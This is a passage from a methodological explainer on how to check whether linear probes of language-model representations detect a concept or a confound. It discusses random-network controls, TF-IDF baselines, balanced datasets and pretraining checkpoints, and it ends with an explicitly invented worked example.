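### A confound learned in pretraining passes the test

Suppose most of the true statements in a dataset are formal, and a truth probe detects only formality, which the model learned to recognise in pretraining. A random network still gives different words different states, but nothing makes it represent "therefore" and "moreover" similarly, so a probe on it will generalise poorly to formal statements with new words. The probe on the pretrained model may easily outperform the probes on all 100 random networks (p = 0.01), even though it detects only formality.

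If a probe's score drops when the model's weights are randomised, the score depends on pretraining. The drop doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or formality, because pretraining taught the model about formality and perhaps also about truth, and randomising the weights removes both. Similarly, truth probes scored near chance on random copies of Llama-3.1-8B. This ruled out high dimension as the explanation for their scores on the trained model, but the probes could still have been detecting a correlate of truth that the model had learned from text.

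Keeping the trained token vectors and randomizing the other weights makes the comparison stricter. The random network then also has information about spelling, topic and common grammatical endings, so if a probe relies on these, the gap in its accuracy between the trained and random networks should shrink considerably. This control would not rule out a confound that emerges only when several layers combine words.

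### When biased test data hide the difference

Probes sometimes do almost as well on random networks as on trained ones. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, probes predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Many researchers concluded from such results that probes learn the task themselves and reveal little about the model.

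Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, traced much of the problem to the test data. They examined 17 datasets in which a probe labels a word, a phrase or a pair of them. In many of these datasets, most test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label, so a probe could label them correctly by memorising. They removed these items and compared BERT with a random copy again. The table gives results for a multilayer probe; the scores on all items are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

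| Task | Items removed | BERT, all items | Random, all items | BERT, remaining items | Random, remaining items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97% | 97% | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Type of name | 87% | 97% | 85% | 87% | 57% |
| Kind of grammatical link | 62% | 93% | 65% | 87% | 44% |
| Whether two words are linked | 68% | 90% | 82% | 87% | 80% |

For parts of speech, removing the test items that a probe could answer by memorising words raised BERT's lead over a random network from 14 to 35 points. A probe can memorise words from a random network too, because the network gives each word a recognisable state. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes are adequate once the test data are clean.

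The lead did not grow everywhere. On the last task in the table it shrank slightly, and with a linear probe it almost disappeared (64.5% for BERT and 63.1% for the random copy). The probe's design probably explains this. The researchers averaged the states of the two words, and a linear probe on an average gives

w · (h₁ + h₂)/2 = (w · h₁)/2 + (w · h₂)/2

The linear probe scores each word separately, so it can't capture whether two words fit together. Its limits can therefore produce low accuracy, or no gap between the two networks, even when the model encodes the relation. On a set of difficult pronouns, the probe was near chance for both networks.

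### What the words alone predict

A text-only baseline is a classifier that learns the probe's labels from the text alone. The usual one, TF-IDF, counts words and short phrases and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this classifier and the strategy of always giving the most common answer.

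Passing a test with random labels does little to show how well a probe will do against a baseline that uses only the words in the text. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy. When trained on shuffled labels, it scored 10.6%, about what guessing would give. That is a 53-point gap, but the probe's lead was only about nine points over a classifier using TF-IDF features (54.6%) and a probe on the token vectors (54.5%).

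Beating TF-IDF shows only that a probe uses something that word counts miss. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that its probes capture structure not recoverable from text alone. In Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF's AUROC was 0.97 for factual sycophancy and 0.91 for opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. A better text classifier might close these gaps.

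The baseline can also fail for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as too little training data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF detected toxic text with an AUROC of 0.904 after training on about 5,000 labelled examples, but only 0.836 after 500. A small training set hurts the baseline more than the probe, because the probe builds on what the model learned in pretraining.

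TF-IDF may also be unable to represent the confound. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, found that a probe on multilingual BERT detected complex sentences better than TF-IDF did. The complex sentences averaged 25 words and the simple ones 14, and the researchers acknowledge that length alone could distinguish the two. TF-IDF normally rescales every text's vector to the same size, which discards much of the length information, so its lower score is weak evidence against length as the explanation.

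### A probe that survives misleading words

The probes in *Structured but Silent* kept their lead on queries with misleading wording. They predict three yes-or-no properties of a user's query: whether it needs outside information, whether it requires calculation or similar processing, and whether it asks for a change such as booking a flight. A query counts as correct only if all three predictions are right. In one misleading query, the user says that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the query already contains the answer.

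| Classifier | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words, word pairs and strings of letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probe's lead over the simplest classifier doubled from 11 to 22 points. If the probe had relied on the same words, its score should have fallen about as far. The comparison with E5, a separate pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors, is useful because E5 can match synonyms, which a word counter trained on 1,600 queries can't do. The E5 classifier still fell just as low. Probes on three other language models scored between 58.2% and 62.3% on the misleading queries.

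This is good evidence that the probes use more than the cues available to the baselines. The probes may still use other cues, such as writing style. GPT-5 wrote the misleading queries, and the researchers kept those whose labels and wording passed a check by another language model, so the queries may share patterns that nobody noticed.

For one of the three properties, whether a query asks for a change, success from words alone does not indicate a confound. The researchers count a query as asking for a change if it contains a verb such as "book", whatever the user ultimately intends. On the relevant misleading queries, the word classifier got 79.5% right and the probe 97.3%. A text-only baseline measures how well words alone predict a property, but whether relying on them is a mistake depends on how the property is defined.

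A probe can beat a baseline on average and still do worse on particular categories. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, probes for reasoning steps beat text-only classifiers on average in all three models. But the text-only classifier was slightly better at detecting decomposition, in which the model breaks a problem into parts, because models introduce this step with stock phrases.

Probes can also pass several controls and still fail to beat TF-IDF. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) trained probes on 22 models to predict how strong the evidence for a medical claim is. The probes scored 11 points higher than a classifier that used length, cautious wording and word frequency, and they stayed above chance when all the claims came from one source. But TF-IDF did better than the probes, and adding the hidden states to it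 did not improve the result for any of the models. After accounting for the TF-IDF score, the correlation between the probe's score and the true grade was only 0.114. The probe could have been detecting the vocabulary of particular kinds of study.

### Matched and reversed data

If an analyst suspects a particular confound, the most direct control is a dataset in which it varies independently of the concept. Suppose a truth probe is right on 98% of statements whose length fits the usual pattern and on 68% of those that break it. Its overall accuracy depends on how common each kind is:

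- If 90% fit the pattern, it scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95%.
- If half fit, it scores 83%.
- If only 10% fit, it scores 71%.

This probe uses both truth and length, and the 30-point gap between the two groups measures the influence of length. A reversed dataset exaggerates that influence, so it is better for detecting a confound than for estimating how well the probe will perform in normal use.

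*Structured but Silent* built some of this balance into its training data. Half of its training queries came from sets of eight about the same situation, with one query for each combination of the three properties. Within these sets, a probe can't infer the answer from the subject matter. The paper notes that differences in style could still reveal the answer.

Even when sentences come in nearly identical pairs, a classifier can sometimes tell the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones by a single word. One pair in the BLiMP benchmark contrasts "There was a rug disappearing" with the ungrammatical "There was every rug disappearing". If "every" appears only in the ungrammatical sentences, a classifier can identify them by that word alone. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that TF-IDF was almost perfect on most of BLiMP's semantic sets, and they warn against using the benchmark to train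 probes. A better design uses all four combinations of "this" or "these" with "customer" or "customers", so that each word occurs equally often in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A classifier that counts word pairs could still solve this task.

Balancing a dataset rules out only the balanced features as explanations. If the confound and the concept are perfectly correlated, the analyst can't rebalance the data, and regressing out the confound would also remove the concept, as it would have for the reasoning types that Sahoo and colleagues studied. The analyst then has to write new examples that separate the two, like the three test sets for lie detectors.

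### Earlier checkpoints and models trained from scratch

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. An early checkpoint is a stricter control than a random network because it has learned which words are common and which occur together. If a truth probe scores as high on a checkpoint that answers factual questions no better than chance as it does on the finished model, the probe may well be detecting something simpler than truth.

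That conclusion isn't certain, since a model can encode a property before its output reflects it, as Pythia-1B did with plural subjects. The opposite result is ambiguous too, because a model learns many things at once. A probe's score can rise along with the model's knowledge of facts because the model is getting better at recognising style.

Training a model from scratch lets the analyst control the corpus. Sato and Sasano did this to trace where spelling information comes from. An analyst who suspects that a truth probe is detecting formality could similarly train one model on a corpus rewritten in a single style and another on the original. If the probe does much worse on the first model, variation in style probably contributed to its score on the second.

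Artificial tasks provide the tightest control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probed models trained on formal problems such as parity, where a rule determines the right label at every position. This made it possible to build a control by swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves any pattern tied to position. The control probes scored 50.0% on parity, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Artificial data like this also contains no web text, so it can't carry the hidden correlations that web text might.

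Training a small model on a rewritten corpus makes an experiment less realistic. A model small enough to train for one experiment may never learn the concept in question, in which case the probe's failure on it is not evidence about a large model. Rewriting a corpus can also change more than intended, since informal text differs from encyclopaedia articles in its subjects as well as its style. Each suspected cause also requires a new training run to test.

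### An invented probe that scores 94%

Suppose a probe on a large model correctly labels 94% of held-out statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true, and most of the true ones are formal. The probe detects only formality, but the analyst doesn't know this. The table lists invented but consistent results for each control and shows how each result bears on four rival explanations of the probe's accuracy.

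| Control | Invented result | Memorised subjects | Telltale words | Length | Formal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label for each subject | 54% on the control task | Ruled out | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 100 networks with random weights | Best one scores 61%, p = 0.01 | Less likely | Less likely | Possible | Possible |
| Text-only classifier | 79% | Less likely | Less likely | Possible | Possible |
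| True and false statements of equal length | 94% | Possible | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Checkpoint that can't yet answer factual questions | 90% | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Small models trained on mixed or uniform style | 88% on mixed, 63% on uniform | Possible | Possible | Possible | More likely |
| Style independent of truth | 50% | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Confirmed |

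An analyst who stopped after the first four rows could truthfully report that the probe had passed every control they had run. The early checkpoint is the first control to indicate a problem, but it doesn't identify the feature. Only the last two controls involve style, and the analyst would run them only if they already suspected style.

The 50% in the last row shows that this probe doesn't detect truth. To find out whether the model encodes truth, the analyst would have to train a new probe on statements in which style and truth are independent, as with the irregular verbs, and then check that probe for confounds too.
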